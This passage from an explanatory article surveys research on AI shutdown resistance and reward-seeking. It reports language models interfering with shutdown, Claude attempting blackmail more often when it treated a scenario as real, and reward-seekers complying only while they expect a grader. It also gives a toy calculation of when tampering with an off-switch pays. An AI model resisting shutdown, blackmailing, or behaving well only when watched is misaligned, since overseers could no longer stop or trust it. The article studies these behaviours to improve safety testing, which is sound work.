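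That is uncomfortable for developers, because variety helped the CoinRun agent learn the right goal. The two findings are compatible because moving the coin around distinguishes "get the coin" from "go right", but not from "get whatever earns reward". The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that ordinary skill never helps a reward-seeker.

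Researchers are now trying to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* on December 3, 2026, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a quantitative framework for describing which pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. If the framework works on the largest models, developers could look for the cause of a bad trait instead of penalising each symptom.

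Reward-seeking is only one of the traits that training might favour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that would do equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is to tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. A model with good aims could then score nearly as well as a reward-seeker, and training would be less likely to replace it.

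### Models that people can still stop

The toy models' most basic prediction, that an agent will interfere with a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task, has held up reasonably well. Several language models did this without being asked to. The tampering models of the 2010s also described agents that pursue reward itself, and the late versions of o3 partly fit that description.

The assumption that an agent has one fixed goal has held up less well. It cannot explain why a sentence in the prompt cut o3's refusals from about nine in ten to one in fifty, or why most models obeyed genuine orders more than 95 per cent of the time without a correction term, a carefully chosen prior or training for neutrality. These results fit Thorstad's view that an agent can have several goals, including respect for instructions. Resistance also did not simply grow with ability, although the power-seeking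 theorems might suggest that it would. The most capable models Palisade tested resisted most, but in ShutdownMod a fairly small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had the highest resistance rates on the command-line tasks.

All of these experiments provide limited evidence about long-term control because the models had little chance of resisting successfully. Suppose the coffee robot is certain that someone will switch it off halfway through its shift, and that trying to disable the switch takes one turn and works with probability s. Leaving the switch alone earns 5 points and the attempt earns 4 + 5s on average, so the robot tampers only if s is above 20 per cent. Below that, it behaves exactly like a robot that respects people's authority. A low rate of resistance today could therefore come from good aims or from a low chance of success, and the toy models predict that an agent held back only by its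 chances will change its behaviour as they improve.

Awareness of being tested creates the same ambiguity. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise their tests as tests when the tests used real developer sessions. This helps, but a model more capable than those judges might notice things they missed. A reward-seeker would also shut down on request as long as it believed a grader rewarded this, so its record would look perfect until it expected no grader.

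Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could measure other tendencies that normally stay hidden because models can tell they are being tested. Researchers could take two copies of a model, teach one that attempts to avoid shutdown usually succeed and the other that they always fail, and then interrupt both. If the first copy resisted more, the model's obedience would depend on whether it expected resistance to work. If both complied equally often, that would be better evidence that the model respects the order than any compliance rate measured so far, provided that both copies believed what they had been taught.
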